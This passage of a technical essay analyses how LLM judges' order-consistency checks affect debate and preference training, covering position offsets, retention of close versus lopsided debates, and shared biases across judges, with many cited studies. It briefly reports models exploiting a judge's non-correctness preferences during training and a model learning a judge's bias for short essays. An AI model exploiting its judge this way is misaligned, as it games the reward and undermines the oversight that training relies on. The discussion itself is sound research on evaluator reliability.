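e^(2q) : e^q(e^b + e^(−b)) : 1.

This is Davidson's formula with d = 2q and ν = (e^b + e^(−b))/2. Chen and colleagues used ν = 1, which describes a judge with no order offset. For b = 2 the right value is about 3.8, and using 1 instead would give a learnt margin of 0.34 rather than 0.8. Even with the right ν, the learnt margin is double the content margin.

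Later work still treats ties as informative. *Reward Lightning* (2026) trains a reward model for generated video with a tie-aware formula of this kind. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) estimates whether each label is correct, reversed or really a tie, and mixes the corresponding losses instead of filtering the data. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the method won 60.5% of comparisons against ordinary DPO, while the next-best method won 55.5%. The estimate comes from the scores of the model in training, so the model's current preferences affect how each label is classified. Value questions have no answer key against which to check the method's corrections.

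How ties enter training does not always matter much. *RENEW* (2026) trained models to predict how mazes and puzzles change, and found only small differences, in both directions, between excluding exact ties and labelling them 0.5. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that draws between chatbots were about 1.4 times as likely on very easy questions and on highly objective ones, so a tie may reflect the question more than how well matched the two sides are.

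The closest published use of the tie rule on value questions is Google DeepMind's *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), which trained a small model on 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments from one assigned ethical framework, such as utilitarianism. It then judged all 28 pairs of its own arguments in both orders, and flips were scored as ties. The Rao–Kupper model turned the results into a strength for each argument, and the reward was that strength with a penalty for length. An argument gains strength by tying with a strong rival and loses it by tying with a weak one, so dropping flips would have discarded information about the ranking.

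After training, reversing the order of the options changed the model's answer to ambiguous moral choices in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. Its moral judgment did not improve on the study's other tests. It sided with whoever told the story about as often as before, and its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It also became less consistent at judging arguments written by people, flipping its verdict on 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%. The experiment can't show whether the tie rule caused any of these results, because no run used another rule. It also didn't test debate training, since the arguments were compared on quality within one framework and never responded to an opponent.

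### Where the model's assumptions may fail

The derivations assume that the effects of content and order add up in log-odds, that the offset is equally large for both sides, and that the two verdicts are independent draws. Judges may violate the last assumption in particular. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, the model most sensitive to order reversed its verdict on 60.9% of pairs after a swap, but on only 10.5% when it read the same order again. Much of the flipping that looks random may therefore be a stable response to position.

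A deterministic judge is the extreme case, since it always picks the side with positive log-odds. It picks A in both orders if q > |b| and B in both orders if q < −|b|. A debate is kept exactly when |q| > |b|, and every flip goes towards the position the judge favours. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reports something close to this. With random sampling turned off, one judge had 929 pure ties, and in 905 of them all four of its calls picked the candidate that came first.

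For a deterministic judge, σ(2q) no longer applies. The kept verdicts always follow the content margin but don't show its size, since a side just over the threshold gets the same label as one far beyond it. Rewards now change in steps rather than smoothly. With b = 2, a trailing speech that improves from a margin of −2.5 to −1 raises its average from 0 to ½. The both-orders reward stays at 0 until the margin passes +2, so the side with the harder case must improve even more before it gets any reward.

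A judge may also make the same mistake about the content in both orders, for example by misreading the same sentence. The mistake then stays in the label, and the second verdict adds less evidence than an independent one would. For a judge with no offset, A's share of the kept debates falls from σ(2q) towards σ(q) as the two readings become identical. With q = 0.4, it falls from 69% towards 60%.

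The offset cancels within each question, even if it varies between questions. With q = 0.4, A wins 69% of kept debates whether b is 0, 2 or 4. But the rule keeps 52%, 22% and 4% of debates in those cases, so the offset affects which questions the model trains on. Averaging keeps every debate but shrinks A's score from 0.60 to 0.54 and then 0.51 as b rises.

The offset does not cancel if coming first helps one side more than the other, as it might if A's speech has a striking opening and B's builds slowly. Suppose B's content is slightly better, so that q = −0.4, and coming first adds 2 to A's log-odds but only 1 to B's. A's log-odds are then 1.6 when it comes first and −1.4 when it comes second. These sum to 0.2, so A wins 55% of the kept debates despite having the weaker content. Collecting more verdicts in both orders would not reveal the error, because a judge with equal offsets of 1.5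 and a true content margin of 0.1 in A's favour would give the same results.

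## What noise the rule removes and what errors it leaves

The judge in the car-ban debate might name the wrong winner, meaning the side with the worse content, because it answers partly at random and would have chosen differently on another reading. It might also favour whichever speech comes first, or misjudge the speeches for a reason unrelated to order, such as trusting A's speech because it has neat headings. A consistency check treats these errors differently, as the examples of three invented judges show.

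| Judge | Wrong in one reading | Debates kept | Wrong among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better side 75% of the time, independently in each reading | 25% | 62.5% | 10% |
| Ignores content and picks the first side 88% of the time | 50% | 21% | 50% |
| Misjudges the same quarter of debates in every reading | 25% | 100% | 25% |

The check works well on the random judge because an error survives only if the judge makes it in both orders. It discards most of the position-follower's verdicts, but the rest survive by accident and carry no information. It removes none of the third judge's errors because they are the same in both orders. Real judges have all of these faults, so a developer would want to know which one causes the most errors.

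### What a flip rate can show

Awuni and colleagues tested whether random variation alone could explain the flips they found. Four families of open models each answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared all six pairs of answers to each prompt in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

Random variation alone gives a flip rate of 2p(1 − p), where p is the judge's chance of picking the answer it prefers on content. This rate can't exceed 50%, even on a mix of easy and hard pairs. A judge that responds only to position, picking the first answer with probability f, flips whenever it picks the same position twice. Its flip rate is therefore f² + (1 − f)², which is never less than 50%.

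| Judge | Flip rate | f, if only position mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 78.8% | 0.88 |
| Yi 1.5 | 53.4% | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 | 47.3% | no solution |
| Qwen 2.5 | 42.1% | no solution |

Each judge saw 1,164 pairs, so if the true rate were 50%, the measured rate would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. Random variation can't explain Gemma's rate, but it is harder to rule out for Yi's.

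When the flip rate is below 50%, it can't identify the cause of the flips on its own. Qwen's 42.1% would fit a judge that has an independent 70% chance of picking the better answer in each order, and about 16% of that judge's order-consistent verdicts would be wrong. It would fit equally well a judge that follows position on 42% of pairs and judges the rest perfectly, so that none of its order-consistent verdicts would be wrong.

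The direction of the flips helps to separate these cases. Random variation alone would send as many flips towards the first position as towards the second. A pair with a consistent verdict contains one pick of each position, so a judge that picks the first position in a share s of its readings must flip on at least 2s − 1 of the pairs. The four judges together picked the first position in 77.8% of readings, which implies a flip rate of at least 55.6%. The measured rate was 55.4%, almost exactly the minimum, so nearly every flip must have gone to the first position, including those by Llama and Qwen. This is a calculation from the two published rates. The paper itself concludes only that flip rates do not establish the cause for Llama and Qwen.

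In the model with a content margin q and an order offset b, the ratio of flips favouring the first position to flips favouring the second is e^(2b), whatever the value of q. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) recorded the direction of flips when three sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model, compared summaries. The largest flipped on only 18% of pairs, but 94% of those flips favoured the first summary, which implies an offset of about 1.4 if its two readings were independent. The two smaller models flipped on 21% and 56% of pairs, and at least 90% of their flips favoured the second summary. These models are long out of date, but comparing the number of flips in each direction is still a useful test for an order offset because it needs only the verdicts that the consistency check already collects.

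### Consistent verdicts on close arguments

An order-consistent verdict can still disagree with people. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested this before they trained their model on moral dilemmas. They took 15,000 pairs of arguments, 1,000 on each of 15 topics, from a collection that crowd workers had rated for quality. Each argument's score was its weighted share of positive ratings, from 0 to 1, and the argument with the higher score counted as the human winner. Two sizes of Google's Gemma 4 judged every pair in both orders.

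| | Smaller judge (4B) | Larger judge (31B) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with the same winner in both orders | 66.5% | 89.3% |
| Agreement with people on those pairs | 78.5% | 80.4% |
| Agreement when the scores differed by at most 0.25 | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| Agreement when the scores differed by more than 0.75 | 93.3% | 95.0% |

The larger judge was much more consistent but hardly more accurate on the pairs it resolved. Multiplying the first two rows shows that order-consistent verdicts contradict the human winner on 14% of all pairs for the smaller judge and 18% for the larger one. Under the drop rule, the larger judge would therefore add more wrong labels to the training data, but also many more right ones (72% of all pairs against 52%).

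A close verdict can be the same in both orders and still be unreliable. On the closest pairs, the larger judge flipped only 16.6% of the time, so the drop rule would keep most of those verdicts, even though they matched human preference only slightly more often than chance. The simple model also predicts this, since a kept debate goes to the leading side with probability σ(2q), which is only 55% when q is 0.1.

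Some of these disagreements may not be errors by the judge. A small gap between two scores can depend on which crowd workers rated each argument, so the human winner of a close pair is uncertain. The ratings also measure how good an argument is, not whether its conclusion is right. But they do let the researchers see which pairs were close. In a debate on a value question, by contrast, the developer sees two verdicts for A whether A was far ahead or barely ahead.

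### Errors that both orders share

Formatting can sway a judge whichever answer comes first. *Judging the Judges* gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown with elements such as headings and bullet points. The study scored style bias as the share of verdicts for the markdown version minus the share for the prose version, averaged over both positions. Four judges scored between 0.40 and 0.76, while GPT-4o scored 0.10. Position bias, measured on the same scale with identical answers, never exceeded 0.04. Requiring the same winner in both orders changed the style bias by at most 0.06.

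The judges' preference for markdown may partly reflect real readability, but people's preference was weaker. In a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators picked the markdown version 57% of the time, while the four biased judges picked it 73% to 97% of the time. Asking the judge to reason step by step helped more than swapping did, lowering the score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. The bias was weakest on creative writing, and the study did not test debate speeches.

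Swapping the order in which the debaters appear also leaves the rest of the judge's prompt unchanged. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied judges that score answers against a written rubric, and found that changing the order within the rubric changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even the judge with the smallest average bias changed its top choice on 21% to 38% of prompts. The average misses these changes because biases in opposite directions on different questions cancel out. If a debate judge reads its criteria in the same order both times, any effect of that order is present in both verdicts.

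Adding a second judge from another company may not catch the errors the swap misses, because different judges often make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 the same 400 pairs with known better answers. Each judge was right on 91% to 93% of them, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation was lower, at 0.21, among ten weaker judges made from five open models with two prompts each.

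The paper converts such correlations into an effective number of judges. With n judges and an average error correlation ρ, the number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The ten open judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones, and the three stronger judges about 1.4. The same formula gives a rough value for having one judge read a debate in both orders. In the test on human-rated arguments, the larger judge's errors in the two orders have a correlation of about 0.7, if each pair it left unresolved counts as one right and one wrong reading. Its two readings are then worth about 1.2 independent ones. This figure is calculated from the published rates, not measured directly.

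Hossain and colleagues showed each pair in a single random order, the same order for every bank of judges. Judges that lean towards the same position would therefore make some of the same errors, and swapping the order could catch those errors. The study doesn't show how much of the correlation between judges' errors would remain after that.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked both orders in *JudgeProfile*, but for descriptions of answers rather than verdicts. They had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and specificity, and counted a reading only if it stayed the same after the answers were swapped. They excluded two models with severe position bias from the main analysis. When two judges both preferred the answer that the reference label rejected, their order-stable attribute readings still agreed 90.9% of the time, almost as often as when both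 preferred the reference winner (92.2%).

With one reading per attribute and no consistency filter, those rates were 76.2% and 79.3%. Filtering for consistency therefore made the judges agree much more, whether or not their overall choices matched the reference. But the high rates cover only the minority of comparisons that passed the filter. Where both judges had rejected the reference winner, both gave a stable reading in only 27% of attribute comparisons.

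The team asked for overall winners in one order only, so these results don't measure how often order-consistent verdicts are wrong. They do show that when two judges named the same winner, their choice contradicted the reference 24% of the time. If all their verdicts were independent and equally accurate, the figure would be about 16%. Many of the reference labels record human preferences, so some of these cases are differences of taste rather than errors.

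Judges also appear to share tastes that people don't. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three models agreed with each other on about 80% of open-ended comparisons but with people on only about 70%. All three favoured the answer shown second, which may account for some of their agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked it more than 60% of the time, so by the 2s − 1 bound it would flip on at least 20% of pairs. Swapping the order would expose that bias but not a shared taste. If several judges consistently favour the car ban, we can't tell from their verdicts whether they share a blind spot or a view about what matters.

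### Why the check lowered scores on misleading pairs

*Judging the Judges* also reported that swapping positions made judges worse on 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. The drop was statistically significant for three of the five judges after correction for multiple tests, at 11.1 points for GPT-4o, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.5 for Llama 3.3. The paper's text gives a range of 3 to 13 points across all five judges, but its results table shows drops of 1.5 to 11.1.

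These drops depend heavily on scoring flips as ties. The reference answer on these pairs is never a tie, so every flip counted as an error, even when the original verdict was right. Under this scoring, the check can hardly ever raise a judge's score. But on the study's ordinary benchmark, 24% of the human labels were ties, so recording a flip as a tie could turn an error into a match.

The drop rule would have removed the flips instead of marking them wrong. The published scores can be used to estimate its effect if each judge was equally accurate in both orders and never declared a tie itself. In that case, the flip rate is twice the fall in the score.

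| Judge | Right in one order | Right in both | Flipped (estimate) | Wrong in both (estimate) | Right among kept pairs (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | 22% | 16% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | 15% | 9% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 | 66.5% | 60.0% | 13% | 27% | 69% |

On these estimates, the labels that remain after dropping flips are more accurate than labels from a single order for all three judges. Dropping flips also discards many correct verdicts, since half of the flipped readings were right. The gain in accuracy varies by judge. Llama's labels improve by less than 3 points, because it chose the misleading answer in both orders on more than a quarter of the pairs.

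### Training on consistent pairs only

In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) used the drop rule to train a small Chinese model to write less formulaically. The model wrote eight short essays for each of 32 prompts, and a stronger model judged 382 pairs of them in both orders. The two verdicts matched in 307 pairs, or 80%. Qian used 240 of these for DPO and held back the other 67.

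After a first run on 89 pairs, the trained model scored 83% in 24 blind comparisons with the original model, with ties counted as half a win. But when Qian trained on all 240 pairs, the model's essays shrank to a median of 75 characters, although the prompt asked for about 300. The judge had preferred the shorter essay in 68% of the order-consistent pairs. That preference passed the consistency check because it did not depend on position, and the model learnt it. The median rose to 156 characters, with a blind score of 77%, when the training objective included a term that also raised the absolute probability of the preferred essays.

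The study did not train a model on all 382 pairs, so it can't show whether dropping the 75 flips helped. No published experiment appears to have trained the same model once on order-consistent pairs and once on all pairs. A fair comparison would also need a random subset the same size as the consistent one, to separate the effect of cleaner labels from the effect of fewer labels. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) applies a similar rule when choosing among a model's finished answers, but it settles flips at random and doesn't train on the verdicts.

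The closest ablations filter on other signs of unreliability:

- *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) kept training examples only when several evaluators agreed. Requiring more of them to agree left fewer examples but raised the trained model's score on a chatbot benchmark. Results peaked when the filter accepted about 3.5% of candidates and declined when it accepted close to 1%.
- *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) removed pairs whose labels disagreed with a reward model. This improved DPO on almost all benchmarks for both of the models it trained.
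- *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) compared removing low-confidence pairs with a method that estimates how reliable each label is. The second approach did better, so removal alone did not account for its gains.

These results make it plausible that dropping unreliable labels can help, at least where benchmarks can measure the benefit. They don't transfer directly to dropping verdicts that flip when the order is swapped, because disagreement between evaluators, or between a reward model and a label, can expose a mistake that one judge would repeat in both orders.

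Reversed labels may also do more damage than labels on pairs that are really tied. When Cho and colleagues removed parts of their label-correction method one at a time, performance dropped far more without the ability to treat labels as reversed than without the ability to treat them as ties. A verdict that is wrong in both orders produces a reversed label, and the drop rule counts it the same as a correct one.

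Comparing two texts side by side also doesn't protect training from a judge's other biases. In a preliminary experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded whichever of two mathematics solutions the judge preferred. The model learnt to exploit the judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. A model can exploit such errors more than position bias because it can't choose where its text appears.

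When researchers train the judge itself, verdicts that flip with the order can be the most useful cases to keep. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) ran a model on chatbot comparisons and multiple-choice questions in different orders, then kept only the cases where the model's answer changed because, according to the paper, these give the strongest signal for learning to ignore order. The training could reward the judge for being right as well as consistent because the source datasets came with human preferences or correct answers, labels that a flipped verdict on a value question doesn't have.

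## Which questions the rule drops

The drop rule tends to remove close debates more often than lopsided ones, so a developer who starts with equal numbers of each will usually end up with mostly lopsided ones. This can happen even if the judge has no position bias. The model with a content margin q and an order offset b predicts the size of the shift, and tests on real texts found shifts of a similar size.

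### How retention depends on the margin

*Retention* is the probability that a debate gets an order-consistent verdict and stays in the data. If p₁ and p₂ are again A's chances of winning when it comes first and second, and the two verdicts are independent,

retention = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Putting in p₁ = σ(q + b) and p₂ = σ(q − b) and simplifying gives

retention = c(q) / (c(q) + c(b)), where c(x) = e^x + e^(−x).

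The function c is smallest at zero and grows in both directions. The rule therefore keeps more debates when the margin is larger, whichever side leads, and fewer when the offset is larger, whichever position the judge favours. If the margin and the offset are the same size, the rule keeps exactly half of the debates.

Suppose half the debates in a dataset are close, with q = 0.4, and half are lopsided, with q = 2.

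| Order offset b | Retention at q = 0.4 | Retention at q = 2 | Close debates as a share of kept data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.519 | 0.790 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.489 | 0.769 | 39% |
| 2 | 0.223 | 0.500 | 31% |

With a strong offset, close debates fall from 50% of the data to 31%. With no offset, they still fall to 40%, because random variation flips close verdicts more often. Removing position bias therefore reduces the shift in this example by only about half.

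A judge with no randomness changes its verdict when the order is swapped only if the margin is smaller than the offset. With such a judge, an offset of just 0.5 would remove all the close debates in this example and none of the lopsided ones, so a less random judge can make the rule drop close debates more selectively.

### Selection on the outcome

The drop rule is a form of *selection on the outcome*, because it keeps or drops each debate based on the verdicts, which are what the model is supposed to learn from. Filtering by topic is different because the topic is fixed before the judge reads anything. If a developer removed every debate about transport, the model would get no practice on transport, but the labels on the other debates would be as accurate as before.

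Following Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s, statisticians call data *missing at random* if the chance that a value is missing depends only on information that remains on record. Data are *missing not at random* if that chance also depends on the missing value itself, as when people with high incomes decline to state their income. Once a developer discards the verdicts that flipped with the order, those verdicts are missing not at random. Unlike a pollster, the developer has seen the missing values and could use them, for example to give the remaining close debates more weight.

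In the simple model, selecting on the outcome distorts the estimates only mildly, although such selection often causes distortions that are hard to undo. The offset cancels and the log-odds double at every margin, so a reward model fitted to enough kept labels would rank the speeches correctly, and halving its scores would restore the true gaps. Conditional logistic regression, a standard method for matched pairs, also sets aside some pairs so that a nuisance term such as b cancels out of the rest.

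This result depends on independent verdicts, an offset that helps both sides equally, and a model that can learn a separate margin for each debate. Suppose instead that a reward model can detect only whether a speech appeals to safety, and must give that feature a single weight. The safety speech trails by 0.4 in the close debates and leads by 2 in the lopsided ones. A judge with no offset would pick the safety speech in 64% of single verdicts. With an offset of 2, the safety speech wins 77% of the kept debates, mainly because most of those debates are lopsided. Language models can draw much finer distinctions, but they also generalise from common cases to rare ones, so a weaker form of this error is likely.

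The size of the learnt margins is less reliable than their direction. At q = 2, A wins 98% of kept debates, so a small sample may contain no wins for B, and the Bradley–Terry scores then have no finite best fit. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas from language models, fits its scores only to verdicts that stay the same when the order is swapped. When the scores have no finite best fit, it reports the ranking and treats the size of the scores as a diagnostic. It also reports the order-sensitive pairs as a separate result, because averaging would hide which comparisons the judge could not resolve.

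Statistics calculated from the kept debates describe only those debates. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) repeats its analysis on pairs with the same answer in both orders and describes the resulting intervals as characterising "the selected population". When it compares two conditions, it uses only pairs that were consistent in both, so both conditions are measured on the same pairs. A developer who compares a debater's win rate before and after training needs the same precaution, because training may also change which debates pass the check.

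### How often judges flip on close pairs

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Bruno Brocai and Maria Becker compared how often verdicts flipped with human estimates of how far apart the two texts were. They used 200 reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and 200 student essays graded from 1 to 6. Six language models judged pairs from each collection in both orders. The table shows how often each model picked the same text both times.

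| Judge | Passages, closest quarter | Passages, widest quarter | Essays, closest quarter | Essays, widest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 74% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 62% | 84% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 70% | 92% | 65% | 94% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 73% | 97% | 77% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 46% | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57% | 96% | 78% | 95% |

Every judge was more consistent on the widest pairs than on the closest. If a dataset had equal numbers of each, dropping flips would reduce the closest pairs' share from 50% to between 37% and 47% for five of the judges. For Gemma 3 4B, the share would fall to 16% on passages and 26% on essays. These shares are calculated from the table.

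For most judges, the shift is about as large as the simple model predicts without an offset, but position bias still caused many of the flips. The four open models ran without random sampling, so their flips were stable responses to order. GPT-5.4-mini favoured the first text in 97% of its flips on passages and the second in 97% of its flips on essays. Three other judges also switched which position they favoured between the two collections. An offset measured on one kind of material may therefore poorly predict which questions the rule will drop from another.

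### Whether losing close debates matters

Brocai and Becker argue that flipped verdicts on close pairs do little harm to a ranking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the true gap between two texts is Δ, the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts differ by |Δ|. When the gap is 0.1, a flipped verdict is therefore almost as compatible with the true scores as the original, and such errors tend to average out over many comparisons. A flipped verdict on a pair with a gap of 3 is strong evidence of a mistake, and repeated mistakes of this kind tend to push a text's score in one direction.

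In their simulation, all the judges agreed with human choices 60% of the time, but those whose errors fell on wide pairs recovered the ranking less well. The real judges showed a similar pattern. Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, consistency on the widest pairs correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.90. On the closest pairs the correlation was 0.25, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few points. Gemma 3 4B flipped on 78% of passage pairs, yet its ranking matched the teachers' about as well as GPT-5.4-nano's, which flipped on 22%. Removing essay pairs with equal human grades slightly improved every judge's ranking.

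This is good evidence that a judge can flip often and still produce a useful ranking, but it doesn't test the drop rule. The paper treats a flip as a tie, and it removed pairs that humans had graded equally, whatever the judge's verdicts were. A ranking also compares each text with many others, so an error in one comparison matters less than it would in a debate, where a speech may face a single opponent on a single question.

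Training also needs different information from ranking. To improve a speech, the algorithm has to detect the effect of small changes, which affect verdicts most when the sides are close. With no offset, the gradient under averaging is 0.24 at q = 0.4 and 0.105 at q = 2, so a close debate provides more than twice the incentive to improve.

In reinforcement learning, however, the drop rule weakens this incentive much more in lopsided debates than in close ones. If the algorithm compares each attempt with the average of the kept attempts, the gradient is

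retention × 2σ(2q)σ(−2q).

With no offset, this is 0.22 for the close debates and 0.028 for the lopsided ones. Close debates therefore become a smaller share of the data but a larger share of the learning signal. This calculation assumes the algorithm samples many attempts at each speech. With an offset of 2 and only four attempts, at least two survive in 22% of groups at q = 0.4. The model learns nothing from the other 78%, because the algorithm has nothing to compare.

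In preference training, dropping flips matters more as the model becomes confident. A flip scored as a tie has no effect while the model favours neither speech, but it would weaken any strong preference that developed later. The drop rule removes this effect, as leaving out tied pairs did for the translation models of Chen and colleagues.

Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve and as the items they compare become more alike. In self-play debate, the debaters are already alike. They are two copies of one model with the same skill, so any large margin has to come from the question or from chance.

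### Questions that drop out for other reasons

Closeness is not always the main influence on which cases the rule keeps. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) tested models as judges that choose the best of three or four generated images. The 300 prompts described everyday scenes in ten countries, such as a Chilean family lunch, and people had already rated how well each image matched its prompt. Each judge saw every set in three rotated orders.

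A small judge, Qwen3-VL-4B, chose the same image in all three orders for 40% of prompts. It did so for 46% when asked only to name its choice instead of ranking all the images. In the main test, it changed its choice on 63% of the prompts where the images' ratings were closest together and on 54% of those where they were furthest apart. The confidence intervals for these two figures overlap.

Retention varied more by country. Of the 30 prompts for each country, the unanimity rule kept 17 for Canada and only 4 for China, so China's share of the data would fall from 10% to 3%. Chance alone would produce differences this large across the ten countries about once in 200 times, according to a chi-squared test on the published counts. The closeness of the images doesn't explain the pattern, because the gap between the best and worst image was wider on average for Japan than for Canada, yet the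 rule kept only 9 of Japan's prompts. The figures for individual countries are rough, with 30 prompts each, but they suggest that a consistency filter can unintentionally change the cultural make-up of a dataset.

The judge also affects what the filter discards. The small judge's choices on rejected prompts were slightly worse than random. A larger judge from the same family, Qwen3-VL-8B, had almost no position bias and was unanimous on 57% of prompts. Its choices on rejected prompts were clearly better than random, so the filter mostly discarded good decisions.

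Questions that involve a trade-off may be especially likely to drop out. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) told six open models exactly how two answers scored on five yes-or-no criteria, such as correctness and concision. They instructed each model to name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and to call the result undetermined if each answer was better on something.

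All six judges named the right winner in both orders on all 2,566 pairs that had a right winner. On the 1,345 pairs where the criteria conflicted, GLM-4-9B named a winner against instructions 81% of the time, but it named the same winner in both orders on only 13%. If a developer kept only GLM-4-9B's order-consistent verdicts, conflicts would fall from 34% of all pairs to 6% of the pairs kept.

The six judges gave 577 order-consistent verdicts on pairs with conflicting criteria, and every one favoured the answer that won more criteria, although the instructions forbade deciding by majority. None of the 518 pairs in which the two answers won the same number of criteria produced an order-consistent winner. The check therefore kept verdicts on trade-offs only where counting criteria could settle them, which amounts to giving every criterion equal weight.

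Models that reasoned before answering violated the instructions in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't supply a weighting that the instructions leave out. In the car-ban debate, for example, the question doesn't specify how much a quieter centre is worth compared with a longer journey for night workers.

### A larger bias among the labels that remain

Dropping flips can also concentrate a bias unrelated to position. When Awuni and colleagues excluded them, the judges' measured preference for answers from their own model family rose from 0.067 to 0.211.

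Part of this increase occurs because draws no longer dilute the average. The two orders agreed on about 45% of pairs, so removing the flips would have raised the figure to roughly 0.15 if they had been spread evenly. That part of the increase doesn't make the bias larger relative to the judges' other preferences, because removing draws magnifies a preference for better answers by the same factor.

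The rest probably comes from the rule keeping more pairs from some judges than from others. All four judged the same number of pairs, but Gemma's verdicts flipped so often that its share falls from 25% of all pairs to about 12% of the consistent ones, while Qwen's rises to about 32%. On the full data, leaving Qwen out as a judge reduced the measured preference from 0.067 to 0.037, so giving Qwen more weight could well increase it.

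The team calls consistency "a post-outcome selection" and doesn't treat 0.211 as even a bound on the bias. The figure still accurately describes the labels a model would train on if a developer kept only the consistent pairs.

In self-play debate, both sides come from the same model family, so this preference favours neither. But a judge's stable lean towards one answer could become concentrated in the same way.

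### Evidence that filtering need not favour easy cases

In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) found that their filter did not favour the cases people were surer about. They created pairs of customer-service conversations by instructing an agent to behave better in one than in the other. Two judge models then checked each pair, and either could remove it by preferring the conversation that was meant to be worse. For 150 pairs, human annotators also chose the better conversation and rated their confidence from 0 to 2. Their average confidence was 1.49 before filtering and 1.51 on the 104 pairs that passed both judges. The pairs the first judge kept and the pairs it removed both averaged 1.49.

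This is only weak evidence about the drop rule. The filter compared a judge's verdict with an intended label and never checked whether the verdict changed when the order did. It could remove an easy pair because the agent had not behaved as instructed. That seems to have happened often, since the human majority agreed with the intended label on only 39% of the pairs the first judge removed. The two judges removed 36 and 10 of the rated pairs, so the study could have missed a difference in confidence smaller than about 0.2.

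The study's retention figures are also evidence for the opposite. Pairs designed to have the widest contrast passed the filter in 72% of attempts, compared with 53% and 57% for the two narrower contrasts.

A filter based on agreement between judges did favour clearer cases. Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, kept pairs of grammar corrections only if three language models preferred the same one. Four people then judged 50 kept pairs and 50 discarded ones. At least three of the four agreed on 62% of the kept pairs but only 38% of the discarded ones, a statistically significant difference. The filter still discarded 19 pairs on which people agreed, and the majority of the language models had matched their preference on 11 of these. This filter also didn't test order, but like the drop rule it selects for agreement between verdicts and needs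 no intended label.

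## What happens to contested value questions

The drop rule can keep contested questions, such as the car ban, because it depends only on whether one judge changes its verdict when the speeches swap places. A judge with a fixed opinion gives stable verdicts even on a question that splits the public.

### Public disagreement and the judge's doubt

A *contested question* is one on which informed people disagree. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) distinguishes this disagreement from moral uncertainty, where a person is unsure which moral view is correct. The drop rule responds to the judge's uncertainty, which may not match disagreement among people.

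Suppose the city's residents are evenly split on the car ban. The judge from the earlier example gives A a content margin of 0.3 and adds 0.8 to whichever side comes first, so the rule keeps the debate about 44% of the time. A different judge gives safety much more weight, and its margin for A on the same speeches is 2. With the same offset, the rule keeps the debate 74% of the time, and 98% of the kept verdicts go to A, though the residents are still evenly split. Conversely, the rule could drop a question on which nearly all residents agree because the judge rates the two sides about equally. The rule may therefore select debates by how strongly the judge favors one side rather than by how much residents agree.

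Model judges do seem to consistently favor one position on a subjective question. In the simultaneous debates that Carro and colleagues (2025) ran on such questions, an average of 84.5% of the judge's verdicts on a question went to the same position. If that rate held on every question and the verdicts were independent, the drop rule would keep 74% of debates, and 97% of those would go to the judge's usual side. The labels would be more one-sided than the judge's verdicts. However, some of the questions were moral choices with a fairly clear answer rather than contested ones.

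*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, all now old, on about 900 questions chosen because people disagree about them. Each question had two defensible answers, and the set included moral dilemmas, political controversies and matters of taste. Each model answered the questions directly, judged pairs of answers, and judged three-round debates between two copies of itself. It could always give a neutral answer or declare a tie. The models were generally most neutral when answering directly. They took sides more often when judging pairs of answers, and debate also made them less neutral on controversies, moral dilemmas and matters of taste. The more decisive judges matched the spread of human answers less well.

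The team concluded that judges keep their initial stance whoever debates. Each judge's rate of ties barely changed with the debaters, but a stable tie rate doesn't show that a judge kept picking the same side. The study also averaged results across the two page orders, so we can't tell how many of the decisive verdicts would have passed a consistency check.

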